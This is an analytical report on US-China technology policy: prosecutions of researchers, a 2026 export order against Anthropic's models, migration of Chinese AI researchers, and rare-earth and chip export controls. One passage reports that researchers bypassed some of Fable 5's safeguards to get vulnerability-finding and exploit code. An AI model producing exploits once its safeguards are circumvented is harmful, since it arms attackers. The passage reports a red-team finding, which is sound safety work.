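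Some cases were about spying. In 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, of trying to steal jet-engine secrets from GE Aviation. But many cases against academics were about failing to disclose Chinese jobs or funding on grant applications, and didn't allege that the researcher had passed on secrets. Prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, in January 2022, a year after his arrest. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, a researcher at the University of Tennessee, after a mistrial. A jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist who isn't of Chinese descent, of lying about his contract with a Chinese recruitment programme.

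MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases in December 2021. It found that nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and that about a quarter had been convicted. The conviction rate is low partly because some defendants were in China and out of reach, so it isn't a fair measure of how often prosecutors were wrong.

The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran the department's national security division, said he had found no evidence of racial bias in its decisions, but that grouping the cases under one name had fed a harmful perception of bias. Prosecutors kept bringing espionage cases. Responsibility for disclosure mostly passed to the agencies that fund research, which now refuse grants, under a 2022 law, to anyone taking part in a "malign" foreign recruitment programme. The House voted in September 2024 to create a similar initiative,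 but the Senate didn't take up the bill.

### The 2026 letter on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department extended the idea of a deemed export from seeing technology to using it. On 12 June Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic, an American AI company, that it would need a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered people abroad, foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Lutnick threatened to prosecute if Anthropic did not comply, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

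Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

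The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic switched both models off for everybody. The company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. An IP address shows a user's rough location but not their citizenship. Even a passport wouldn't have been enough, because these rules count a French tourist in New York as a foreign person but not a Chinese citizen with a green card.

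Lutnick cited two legal grounds: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. But the firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

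It is also unclear whether using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users send questions and get answers but never see the model's weights or source code. BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government's best reply would be distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on many of another model's answers and so copies some of its abilities. The essay counters that engineers can also, with much effort, reconstruct source code from the finished program (object code), yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. That seems the better reading of the regulations, but no court decided the point. According to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and dropped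 its case after access returned.

Anthropic also disputed the danger. In its tests, every other model could produce the same exploit, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company had an obvious interest in playing down the finding, but if its tests were right, barring foreigners from Fable didn't keep this particular ability from anyone in China.

The government lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick allowed access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign staff, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) says the list had around 100 organisations. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and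 access to Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to future models. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) calls the result a fragile truce.

The order was poorly targeted as a measure against China. Anthropic already refused to serve Chinese-controlled companies, so nearly everyone who lost access was American or from a third country. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) take the order as proof that even allies can lose access to American models within days. As one hedge, they recommend open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, though many of the best of these are Chinese.

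### How China recruits people and keeps them

China's government began paying scientists to move or return to China well before the chip controls. The Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008, offered overseas researchers salaries, laboratories and a signing bonus, and had recruited more than 7,000 people by 2017. Officials stopped publicising it after the FBI began scrutinising it. Reuters reported in 2023 that a successor called Qiming was recruiting chip experts with bonuses of 3 million to 5 million yuan, or about $420,000 to $700,000. Some ASML veterans who joined the EUV project received similar sums and worked under false names, according to Reuters' report on the prototype.

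Joining such a programme is legal in itself. American prosecutors have objected to recruits who hid their contracts from an employer or funder, or who brought technology that wasn't theirs.

In October 2025 China also introduced the K visa for young foreign graduates in science and technology. Unlike an H-1B, it needs no sponsoring employer. Beijing had announced the visa in August, but many commentators called it a response to the American $100,000 payment, which took effect ten days before the visa did. Many Chinese internet users complained that Chinese graduates couldn't find work.

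The Chinese government has moved towards restricting travel by people already in the country's AI industry. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that travellers might disclose secrets, or that Washington might have them detained for leverage, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive at American request in 2018. Anyone who still chose to go was told to report their plans beforehand. The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. These limits came as instructions to companies and individuals, and no published law sets out whom they cover or how to appeal.

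### Whether keeping people out protects technology

The security case for these rules is that much of what chipmakers and AI researchers know isn't written down. A factory can buy a machine and still get poor yields for years because its engineers haven't learned to run it. Someone who has done the work elsewhere can save them that time. Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC, joined SMIC in 2017 and led its move to more advanced processes.

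Some people also steal technology. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer at Google, copied more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres while setting up a business in China and applying to a recruitment programme in Shanghai. A jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026. Google had the kind of internal controls that BIS relies on, but Ding had been copying files for about a year before the company found out.

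These cases support better checks inside companies more than refusing visas. Liang is from Taiwan and the ASML veterans learned their trade in the Netherlands, so no American rule on Chinese students would have applied to them. A stricter visa policy might have stopped Ding, but it would also have excluded many engineers who never stole anything.

Supporters of openness argue that each Chinese researcher who settles in California adds to American AI and is lost to China's. They often cite Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped to found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. American officials accused him of communism in 1950, held him under partial house arrest and let him leave in 1955 for China, where he built up the country's missile programme. He is an extreme example, and nobody knows how many AI researchers resemble him. But the State Department cannot keep expertise out of China by refusing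 visas, as BIS can keep out chips by blocking their sale, because the researchers it turns down are usually in China already and will probably work there.

The strength of the argument depends on how many Chinese graduates would stay in the United States if allowed to, and on what those who return take with them. A student who learns for six years in an American laboratory and then joins Huawei is a loss for American security, even if he breaks no law. Proclamation 10043 is easiest to defend on this ground, since graduates of military-linked universities may be more likely to go back to defence work. Rubio's "critical fields" category is much harder to defend, because it covers the students American AI companies most want to hire.

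Beijing's policies give some support to the case for openness. It pays large bonuses to bring experts home and discourages its AI staff from travelling abroad, which would make little sense if it expected to gain from free movement in both directions. The travel limits are ambiguous evidence that it fears emigration, because they are also meant to prevent leaks and arrests. The bonuses are better evidence, since Chinese officials wouldn't need to offer half a million dollars to engineers who would return anyway.

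## Where Chinese AI researchers train and work

Through 2018, nine in ten Chinese citizens who completed an AI doctorate in the United States stayed for at least five years, according to *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I*, in which Georgetown's CSET summarises its own estimate. If that still holds, admitting Chinese students is an easy way for the United States to win talent from China.

Two more recent studies counted different people, so their findings can both be roughly right even though they seem to contradict each other. One found that nearly all the leading Chinese researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still there six years later. The other found that most of the DeepSeek authors who had worked or studied in the United States ended up in China.

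### Counting the authors at one conference

Much of the evidence comes from the author lists of NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. MacroPolo, a think tank that closed in 2025, treated these authors as a sample of the field's best researchers. Its early estimate (2019) covered about 2,800 Chinese authors over the previous decade. Roughly three quarters worked outside China, and 85% of those had gone to the United States.

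For its later counts, MacroPolo chose papers at random and looked up every author's degrees and employer on LinkedIn and personal websites. Its *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* reports samples of 175 papers with 675 authors in 2019 and 186 papers with 867 authors in 2022, with a margin of error of 7%. MacroPolo bases a researcher's origin on where they earned their undergraduate degree, so someone who grew up in Shanghai and went to college in Illinois counts as American. "Chinese-trained" below means having a Chinese undergraduate degree.

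Two groups repeated the exercise for the 2025 conference. The Economist took a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors. Carnegie's China centre used AI tools to look up more than 10,000 of the conference's 25,677 authors, and published the results in September 2026 as Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*

| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 (Carnegie) | 2025 (The Economist) |
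|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese-trained | 29% | 47% | 57% | 51% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42–46% | 34% | 32% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27–28% | 41% | 37% |
| Chinese-trained authors who work in China | 37% | 57–58% | 69% | 68% |

The two counts for 2025 differ by six percentage points on the share of authors who are Chinese-trained. A sample of 600 papers has a margin of error of about four points, so chance could explain part of the difference. Carnegie's sample is much larger, but its size wouldn't correct the bias if its software found some authors' careers more easily than others'. The counts agree almost exactly on the share of Chinese-trained authors who work in China, which is the most important figure here.

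China's lead at NeurIPS probably overstates its lead in talent. The Economist points out that Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to win promotion, while many of America's best researchers work in secretive companies that publish little. Those companies employ many Chinese researchers. According to a leaked list, half of the first staff of Meta's superintelligence lab came from China. Of 483 people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5, some of them in marketing or design, 15% had at least one degree from China.

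Carnegie also reports that in 2025 the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. These figures match the difference between the number of people in the sample who work in each country and the number who took their first degree there, so they reflect moves made over whole careers rather than in a single year.

The same caution applies to Carnegie's ratio of 30 Chinese-trained researchers in the United States for every American-trained one in China, down from 46 in 2022. China trains more than four times as many of these authors, so more of them could move. After adjusting for that, a Chinese-trained author is still about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American-trained author is to work in China. China's gains come overwhelmingly from its own graduates. It also tries to recruit foreign researchers, but The Straits Times' *In race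 with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes the effort as a struggle.

### Researchers who were already in the United States

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) took the 100 Chinese-trained researchers at American institutions in MacroPolo's 2019 sample and looked up where each worked in 2025. This shows whether individuals moved, which conference counts can't do because they compare different people each time.

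Of the 100 researchers, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. Among those who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. With a sample this small, the true share who stayed could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 92%. Even at 79%, most stayed through the pandemic, the chip controls and the last years of the China Initiative. Sheehan told KrASIA that America's success in keeping them was "honestly quite surprising" (*Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*).

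The ten who went to China were unusually accomplished. Five became professors at leading universities, two took senior jobs at large technology companies and two founded start-ups. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and now runs Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. When his supervisor told an Apple executive that Yang was going home, the executive offered to let him work from Apple's Beijing office, according to a Bloomberg story summarised by the Chinese news site ifeng. A retention rate of 87% gives every researcher equal weight, but Yang's departure probably mattered more to China than most of the other nine departures did.

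The study's main limitation is that everyone in it had moved to the United States by 2019. It doesn't cover people who finished a degree in 2021 and left, or who never applied.

### How high retention and a growing Chinese workforce fit together

The conference has grown enormously, and this explains most of the apparent contradiction. Multiplying the number of authors each year by the shares in the samples gives rough totals:

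| NeurIPS | All authors | Chinese-trained, working in the US | Chinese-trained, working in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,500 | 900 | 600 |
| 2022 | 12,500 | 2,000–2,200 | 3,300 |
| 2025 | 25,700 | 2,900–3,700 | 8,900–10,100 |

The number of Chinese-trained authors in the United States more than tripled in six years, so there was no exodus. But the number in China grew about fifteenfold. The United States kept the people it had and continued to attract more, while China's universities and companies absorbed most of a much larger new generation. (The totals for 2019 and 2022 may count people with several papers more than once, which would make the real growth slightly faster.)

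Other counts also show a young and growing Chinese workforce. The data firm Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, according to ifeng's summary of a Washington Post article by Damien Ma, who co-wrote the Carnegie count. According to The Economist, 47% of China's researchers are students, compared with about 30% in the West. The Association for Computing Machinery publishes about 40,000 articles a year. In 2025, 40% of them had a corresponding author based in China, twice the share in 2020, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

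The current figures are also hard to interpret because many young researchers are still students or postdocs and haven't yet had to choose where to settle. *China AI Atlas*, an anonymous website still in alpha, infers when researchers with Chinese affiliations finished their doctorates, and finds 164 in the 2015 cohort and 1,480 in the 2025 cohort. It covers only people who published from 2020 onwards, so it misses older researchers who had stopped by then and exaggerates the growth. Still, it sensibly suggests that the large recent cohorts may follow the older ones, in which a fair number of those who studied abroad came back, often years later.

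### DeepSeek's authors

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traces the careers of the 223 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. OpenAlex, a free catalogue that links researchers to their publications and employers, had affiliations for 201 of them. Of these, 111 had only ever been at Chinese institutions, while 49 had been at an American one, 31 of them for just a year.

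In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, published an update covering seven papers and their 356 authors. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations, 145 (53.5%) had only been at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3% ended up in China. Johnston and Zegart conclude that the United States has two problems: it trains people who leave, and China now produces top researchers who never come.

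The evidence for the second problem is better than for the first. A Chinese graduate of Stanford who stayed in California would be writing papers for Google or a university, so wouldn't appear among DeepSeek's authors. A list of a Chinese company's staff will nearly always show that most of them returned to China, whatever share of all graduates did so. To measure retention, researchers have to start with people in the United States, as Sheehan and Zhuang did.

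OpenAlex also seems to have confused some of the authors with other people. Many Chinese researchers share the same name in the Latin alphabet, and the American affiliations in the 2025 study include Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer centre in Houston. The study lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among those who moved back and forth between the two countries, though he studied at Zhejiang University and built his hedge fund and DeepSeek in Hangzhou. Merging two people's records adds foreign jobs that the DeepSeek author never had. It also adds the other person's citations, which may partly explain why the authors with American ties look like the most accomplished group.

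Correcting these errors would raise the share who never left China. Excluding support staff would lower it, because DeepSeek credits its data annotators and its business and compliance staff as authors. They made up about a quarter of the names on its V3 paper, and such jobs rarely require a foreign doctorate. The figure of just over half could therefore be too low or too high. The Economist has a clearer finding, that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a degree from outside China.

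### Students and scientists who return

China's education ministry says 570,600 students went abroad in 2025 and 535,600 came back, according to ifeng, which cites Bloomberg. These figures cover all subjects and destinations, including one-year master's courses in Britain. Most of the students who returned in 2025 had left in earlier years, when the number leaving was different, so the ratio of the two figures, 94%, is not the share of students who return.

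In 2019, 12% of the Chinese authors at NeurIPS who had earned graduate degrees abroad were back in China, according to The Economist. By 2025 the share was 28%. The 2025 share is higher than the 10% in Sheehan and Zhuang's study partly because it includes people who studied outside the United States and people who left soon after graduating. The increase is still clear, and it is the best evidence that returning to China has become more common among Chinese AI researchers who study abroad.

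Established scientists in other fields have also been returning to China. *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, 2026) counts 31 returning scientists in 2004 and 1,409 in 2022. Nearly 10,000 returned over the period, more than half of them from the United States.

After returning, chemists did better than similar colleagues who stayed in the United States, while life scientists did worse. Returnees also helped the scientists they worked with. The Stanford Center brief describes a comparison of Chinese scientists who already had foreign co-authors before they first wrote a paper with a returnee. Their research improved after that paper and stayed better. Because they already worked internationally, the comparison helps to separate the returnee's contribution from the general benefit of foreign collaboration,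 although scientists whose careers are already improving may also find it easier to attract a returnee. If the same is true in AI, even a few returnees could improve the work of other researchers.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* that researchers who move take "tacit knowledge" with them, such as a sense of which research questions are worth asking.

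### Why fewer leave and more return

American policy is an obvious possible cause. The China Initiative ran from 2018 to 2022, and the visa ban on graduates of universities linked to the Chinese military began in 2020. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey of university researchers who identify as Chinese, in which 42% felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Chinese engineers also told Sheehan and Zhuang about customs officers who searched and confiscated phones and laptops.

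A survey like this can show that fear was widespread, but not how many people left because of it. People who felt targeted may also have been more willing to respond. Among the AI researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed, few left, whatever fears they had.

Comparing research before and after 2018 has different problems. The Wire China reports that papers written jointly by Chinese and American researchers have become a smaller share of the total. That would happen even if the number of joint papers stayed the same, because Chinese teams now publish so many papers on their own. The pandemic also disrupted travel during this period, and daily flights between the two countries were still below 30% of their earlier level in late 2025. A more convincing study would compare American scientists who had Chinese co-authors before 2018 with similar scientists whose co-authors were in, say, Germany.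 If only the first group's work suffered, travel and the general growth of science would be weaker explanations, though travel could still explain part of the difference because China kept its borders closed for longer.

The share of Chinese-trained authors working in China rose by 20 points between 2019 and 2022 and by 12 points in the next three years. Chip controls can't explain the larger rise, because authors submitted their papers for the 2022 conference that spring, before the first controls, but the China Initiative, the visa ban and the pandemic all could.

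India provides a rough comparison, since the US had no such initiative or visa ban for Indians. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) found that nearly all Indian AI researchers went abroad in 2019, but a fifth stayed to work in India in 2022. This change is about as large as China's. The Indian sample is small and the two countries differ in many ways, but the comparison suggests that the pandemic and growing industries at home would have kept many more Chinese researchers in China regardless of US policy.

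People who returned to China mostly cite work and family as their reasons. The early-career researchers The Economist interviewed mentioned a strong job market, interesting opportunities and being near relatives, though some still thought America had the better research environment. Guo Yichen, an entrepreneur with degrees from Berkeley and Harvard, told Bloomberg that Chinese investors and local governments valued his background more than anyone in Silicon Valley would. A researcher who joined the Chinese AI company Zhipu after studying at MIT said he went back for his wife.

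Political pressure keeps some people out directly. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after members of Congress asked it to document its researchers' ties to China. Those students had applied and been admitted, so their own preferences can't explain why they didn't come. Fudan University's summary of Stanford's *AI Index 2026* reports a notable decline in America's ability to attract AI talent worldwide, which suggests that some of the causes are not specific to China.

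### Engineers in chipmaking

Author lists reveal little about where chipmaking engineers train and work, because the engineers who raise a factory's yield seldom publish what they know. Most of the evidence comes from individual cases, such as Liang Mong-song's move from Taiwan's chip industry to SMIC and the former ASML staff on the EUV project in Shenzhen. These cases don't show how many other engineers moved and made little difference, because such moves rarely make the news.

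A chip engineer's knowledge also depends more on equipment than an AI researcher's does. Someone who spent ten years aligning ASML's mirrors is of limited use to a company without mirrors of that quality. Controls on chipmaking tools therefore reduce what China gains from hiring such engineers, though they also give Chinese companies a reason to pay more for them. American visa policy has almost no effect on this hiring, since most of the engineers move to China from countries other than the United States.

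The 2022 rule on Americans who support Chinese chip factories affected the training of Chinese engineers, who had been learning from the toolmakers' staff who then left. Patents name their inventors, so a researcher could get a fuller count of people who have moved to Chinese companies by looking for those who patented inventions for TSMC or ASML and later for a Chinese company. This would miss anyone working under a false name.

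### Whether US policy slowed the flow of skill

By turning Chinese students away, the United States probably stops some of them from taking American training home, but it also loses the large majority who would have stayed. The hostile atmosphere may also have pushed some established researchers to return to China, though in AI that number looks small.

US policy on Chinese researchers is more likely to have helped China's AI industry than hurt it. About one in ten of the leading researchers whom the United States had attracted by 2019 had gone to China six years later. Turning away ten similar people to stop that one from leaving does the United States more harm than good, unless the one is as important as Yang Zhilin or the ten come from defence laboratories. Ma reaches a similar conclusion and wants the visa ban repealed, because America's progress in AI depends so heavily on researchers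 from China. Policy has probably still mattered less than the growth in China's own universities and jobs, which would have kept most of the new generation at home anyway.

Researchers could use the visa ban itself to test this, because it covers graduates of some Chinese universities and not others. Carnegie's data on more than 10,000 authors includes where they took their first degrees. Researchers could count the Beihang graduates who went on to American doctorates before and after 2020, then do the same for a similar university that the ban doesn't cover. If Beihang's numbers fell much further, the ban caused the difference. If both fell equally, the pandemic and better opportunities in China would be the likelier causes. Researchers would then need to find out where the missing Beihang graduates went, because a doctorate in Singapore or Britain adds less to Chinese AI than one in Beijing.

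## How far the United States depends on China, and how Beijing has used it

Controls on chips, machines and people limit what China can get from the United States and its allies. Derisking also means relying less on China, and the United States has made slower progress on that. In 2025, the Chinese government used American dependence on Chinese minerals to get a US export control suspended.

### What AI hardware needs from China

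| Input | Where it enters the supply chain | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | Power-conversion chips in servers, and lasers that send data through optical fibre | Produces about 99% of raw gallium |
| Germanium | Optical fibre between racks and buildings, and some of the chips that drive the lasers | Refines roughly 60% |
| Rare-earth magnets | Motors in chipmaking machines, vacuum pumps, hard drives and fans | Makes about 90% |
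| Older chips | Power management and control on server boards | Had about 30% of world capacity at 28 nm and above in 2023 |
| Circuit boards | The boards on which manufacturers mount all the chips | Makes more than half |

The magnets matter most for chipmaking. A lithography machine uses magnetic motors to position each wafer under the lens to within about a nanometre. The strongest magnets combine iron and boron with neodymium, one of the 17 metals known as rare earths. Manufacturers often add a little dysprosium or terbium so the magnets stay strong when hot.

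An AI processor contains very little of any of these minerals, so a Chinese embargo would first delay new machines, spare parts and data centres. It wouldn't immediately stop TSMC from making Nvidia's chips. Similarly, the American controls on chipmaking equipment leave existing factories running.

American chipmakers buy 95% of their equipment and materials, worth roughly $27 billion a year, from companies based in the United States, Europe and Japan. But suppliers make only 68% of these inputs there, according to a Semiconductor Industry Association report that Liang and Wang (2026) summarise in *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests*. Companies from the three regions must therefore make at least $7 billion worth elsewhere. Ruberry (2026), in *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*, puts the share that originates in China at just over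 5%, which would be about $1.4 billion.

The dollar value of an import is a poor guide to the leverage it gives the supplier. A toolmaker can't ship a $100 million machine without its magnets, however cheap they are. The same is true of gases. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) estimates that a $5 billion industry of specialty gases and chemicals supports a $1 trillion chip industry, and that a few suppliers dominate the gases used for leading-edge chips.

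Older chips may become a larger problem. *Chained to China* (2025), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress, warns that China's rapid expansion of older-chip production could put competitors out of business and leave the United States dependent on Chinese chips for many kinds of electronics.

China also depends on the United States. According to Bloomberg Economics, China's boom in hardware exports relies on the construction of American data centres, and a slowdown in building them could hurt China's economy more than it helped China strategically (Hsiao 2026, *Why US midterm sweep could cost China's AI exports*). Beijing therefore has a reason not to use its leverage fully.

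### China's restrictions from 2023 to mid-2025

Beijing announced most of its mineral controls within days of a measure by Washington or one of its allies:

| Foreign measure | Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2023: the Netherlands publishes its licensing rule for DUV machines | 3 July 2023: licences for gallium and germanium |
| 17 October 2023: BIS tightens its chip rules | 20 October 2023: licences for more types of graphite, used in batteries |
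| 2 December 2024: BIS restricts high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | 3 December 2024: ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| 2 April 2025: President Trump announces worldwide tariffs | 4 April 2025: licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them |

The dates suggest retaliation, but Chinese officials are unlikely to have designed a licensing system for graphite in three days. They probably had the measures ready and waited for an occasion to use them.

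The 2024 ban covered sales to the United States, so traders got around it by shipping through other countries, much as they have with the American chip controls. Reuters reported in July 2025 that American imports of antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico had jumped after the ban, although neither country mines much antimony.

The April 2025 licence requirements were harder to avoid because they covered exports to every destination. China's magnet exports in May were about three quarters lower than a year earlier, and Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it ran short of magnets. Within weeks Washington was using its own export controls to bargain for minerals. In late May BIS told the makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China. It withdrew the requirement in early July, after Beijing agreed to approve rare-earth exports faster. Nvidia got its H20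 reprieve the same month.

### The affiliates rule

The affiliates rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, applied the Entity List's restrictions to any company that listed parties own by half or more. Exporters had to work out ownership in two ways:

- They add up the stakes of all listed owners. If one listed company owns 30% of a firm and another owns 25%, the total is 55% and the firm is restricted.
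- They follow ownership down the chain. If a listed company owns 60% of a firm that owns 60% of a second firm, both are restricted, although the listed company's indirect stake in the second is only 36%.

An exporter that didn't know who owned a customer had to find out or apply for a licence. This moved much of the work from BIS to companies, and extended the restrictions to thousands of firms that were not on any list. The restrictions passed only from owners to the firms they owned, so a listed company's sister firm could keep buying if their common parent wasn't listed.

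One company the rule covered was Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips owned by Wingtech, a Chinese company that BIS had listed in December 2024. The day after the rule took effect, the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's management, citing failures of governance. Court papers later showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia's Chinese chief executive would probably have to leave for the company to get an exemption.

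Beijing responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's factory in Guangdong, which packages most of the company's chips. Nexperia makes many of the wafers in Hamburg, but carmakers couldn't get the finished chips, which often cost only a few cents each, and Honda had to cut production in North America. Beijing allowed civilian exports again in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order.

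### The October 2025 rare-earth rules

On 9 October 2025, ten days after the affiliates rule took effect, China's commerce ministry announced much broader controls. They added five rare earths (holmium, erbium, thulium, europium and ytterbium) to the seven China already controlled. They also covered equipment for processing rare earths, some battery materials and industrial diamonds.

The ministry borrowed heavily from American law. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export a product, even between two other countries, if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the product's value. The usual American threshold for US content in foreign goods is 25%. Another clause, much like the US foreign direct product rule, covered foreign goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology. The ministry would generally refuse licences for foreign military users, companies on its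 own lists, and subsidiaries at least half owned by those companies.

It would also require exporters to get case-by-case approval for rare earths used to make advanced chips (logic chips at 14 nm or below, or memory with 256 layers or more) or the machines for them.

If ASML sold TSMC a $100 million lithography machine containing $100,000 of controlled Chinese rare earths, ASML would need Beijing's permission to ship the machine from the Netherlands to Taiwan. Chinese officials would struggle to inspect the machine, but they could ask ASML's suppliers for paperwork and refuse magnets to any that didn't provide it.

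Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff and controls on "critical software". The two governments reached a truce a month before the 0.1% threshold was due to take effect, so it never became clear how strictly Beijing would apply it.

### The truce

Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. The United States halved one of its tariffs and suspended the affiliates rule for a year. China suspended its October rules for the same period and agreed to buy American soybeans. It also suspended the 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

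The White House said China would issue general licences that amounted to removing the mineral controls it had imposed since 2023. More than a year later, however, exporters still needed case-by-case licences for the seven rare earths China restricted in April 2025, including dysprosium and terbium, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Beijing had therefore suspended the broadest controls it had threatened but kept the April 2025 licensing rules, which had already caused factories to close.

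When the year ended, neither side let its measures return, but they bought only about two months:

| Measure | Status after November 2026 |
|---|---|
| American affiliates rule | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| China's October 2025 rules | Suspended to 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on dual-use exports to 16 American organisations | Suspended for two months from 10 November |
| China's ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Suspended to 27 January 2027 |
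| China's April 2025 licences for seven rare earths | In force |

AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry gave no details when it extended the rare-earth pause. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) linked the ministry's decision on the 16 entities to a round of trade talks held in New York and Washington in September. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) covers the separate extension for gallium and the other minerals.

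Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and, on 19 November, Shenzhen. In Shenzhen they discussed roughly $60 billion of tariff reductions, agreed to continue the truce and promised "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance 2026, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*). But no tariff changed (China Briefing 2026, *Shenzhen APEC 2026*), and the disputes over AI chips and export controls stayed open (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Trump had gained little from the three summits.

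Washington tightened its controls despite the truce. BIS issued its rule on rented computing four days before the Shenzhen meeting. On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, the suspected chip diverter, on the Entity List with six other Southeast Asian firms. Beijing announced its extension for gallium, germanium and antimony the next day. It may have judged that these measures didn't break the truce, or been saving its response for January.

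### What bargaining does to a security control

BIS justified the affiliates rule as a way to stop dangerous companies from buying through subsidiaries. When it extended the rule's suspension, it cited the earlier dates and its legal powers but didn't argue that the danger had fallen. Critics can fairly ask how much the rule was needed if the government could suspend it in exchange for concessions on magnets and soybeans.

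Defenders of suspending the affiliates rule in exchange for magnets argue that a magnet shortage would have closed American factories within weeks, while the rule would have taken years to weaken China's chip industry. They add that a suspension is easier to reverse than a repeal. The United States had also bargained over controls before, when the first Trump administration lifted its ban on ZTE in exchange for a fine and new management.

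Suspending an American control in response to a broad Chinese threat creates problems for Washington later. Chinese officials learned that such a threat can work, so they have reason to prepare another. Companies learned that they might not have to comply with controls if they wait. Allied governments learned that Washington will trade away measures it calls essential, which makes it harder to ask the Dutch, on security grounds, to give up ASML's sales. China has some of the same problems, because it too called its October rules a matter of national security and then suspended them in a trade deal.

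Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) models where bargaining might lead. In one scenario Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese firms rent American compute through American cloud companies. In the other, the government enforces its controls on renting and smuggling strictly and withdraws the H200 licences. The figures give the compute installed in the United States as a multiple of what Chinese firms can use:

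| Scenario | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Enforcement gives the United States a larger lead in every column. But a strict policy with fast Chinese growth produces the same lead in 2030 as a bargaining policy with slow growth. If strict controls caused Chinese production to take off, as Nvidia has argued, the United States would have had a larger lead for a few years but no extra lead by 2030. The temporary gain would still be valuable to anyone who expects decisive AI before 2030.

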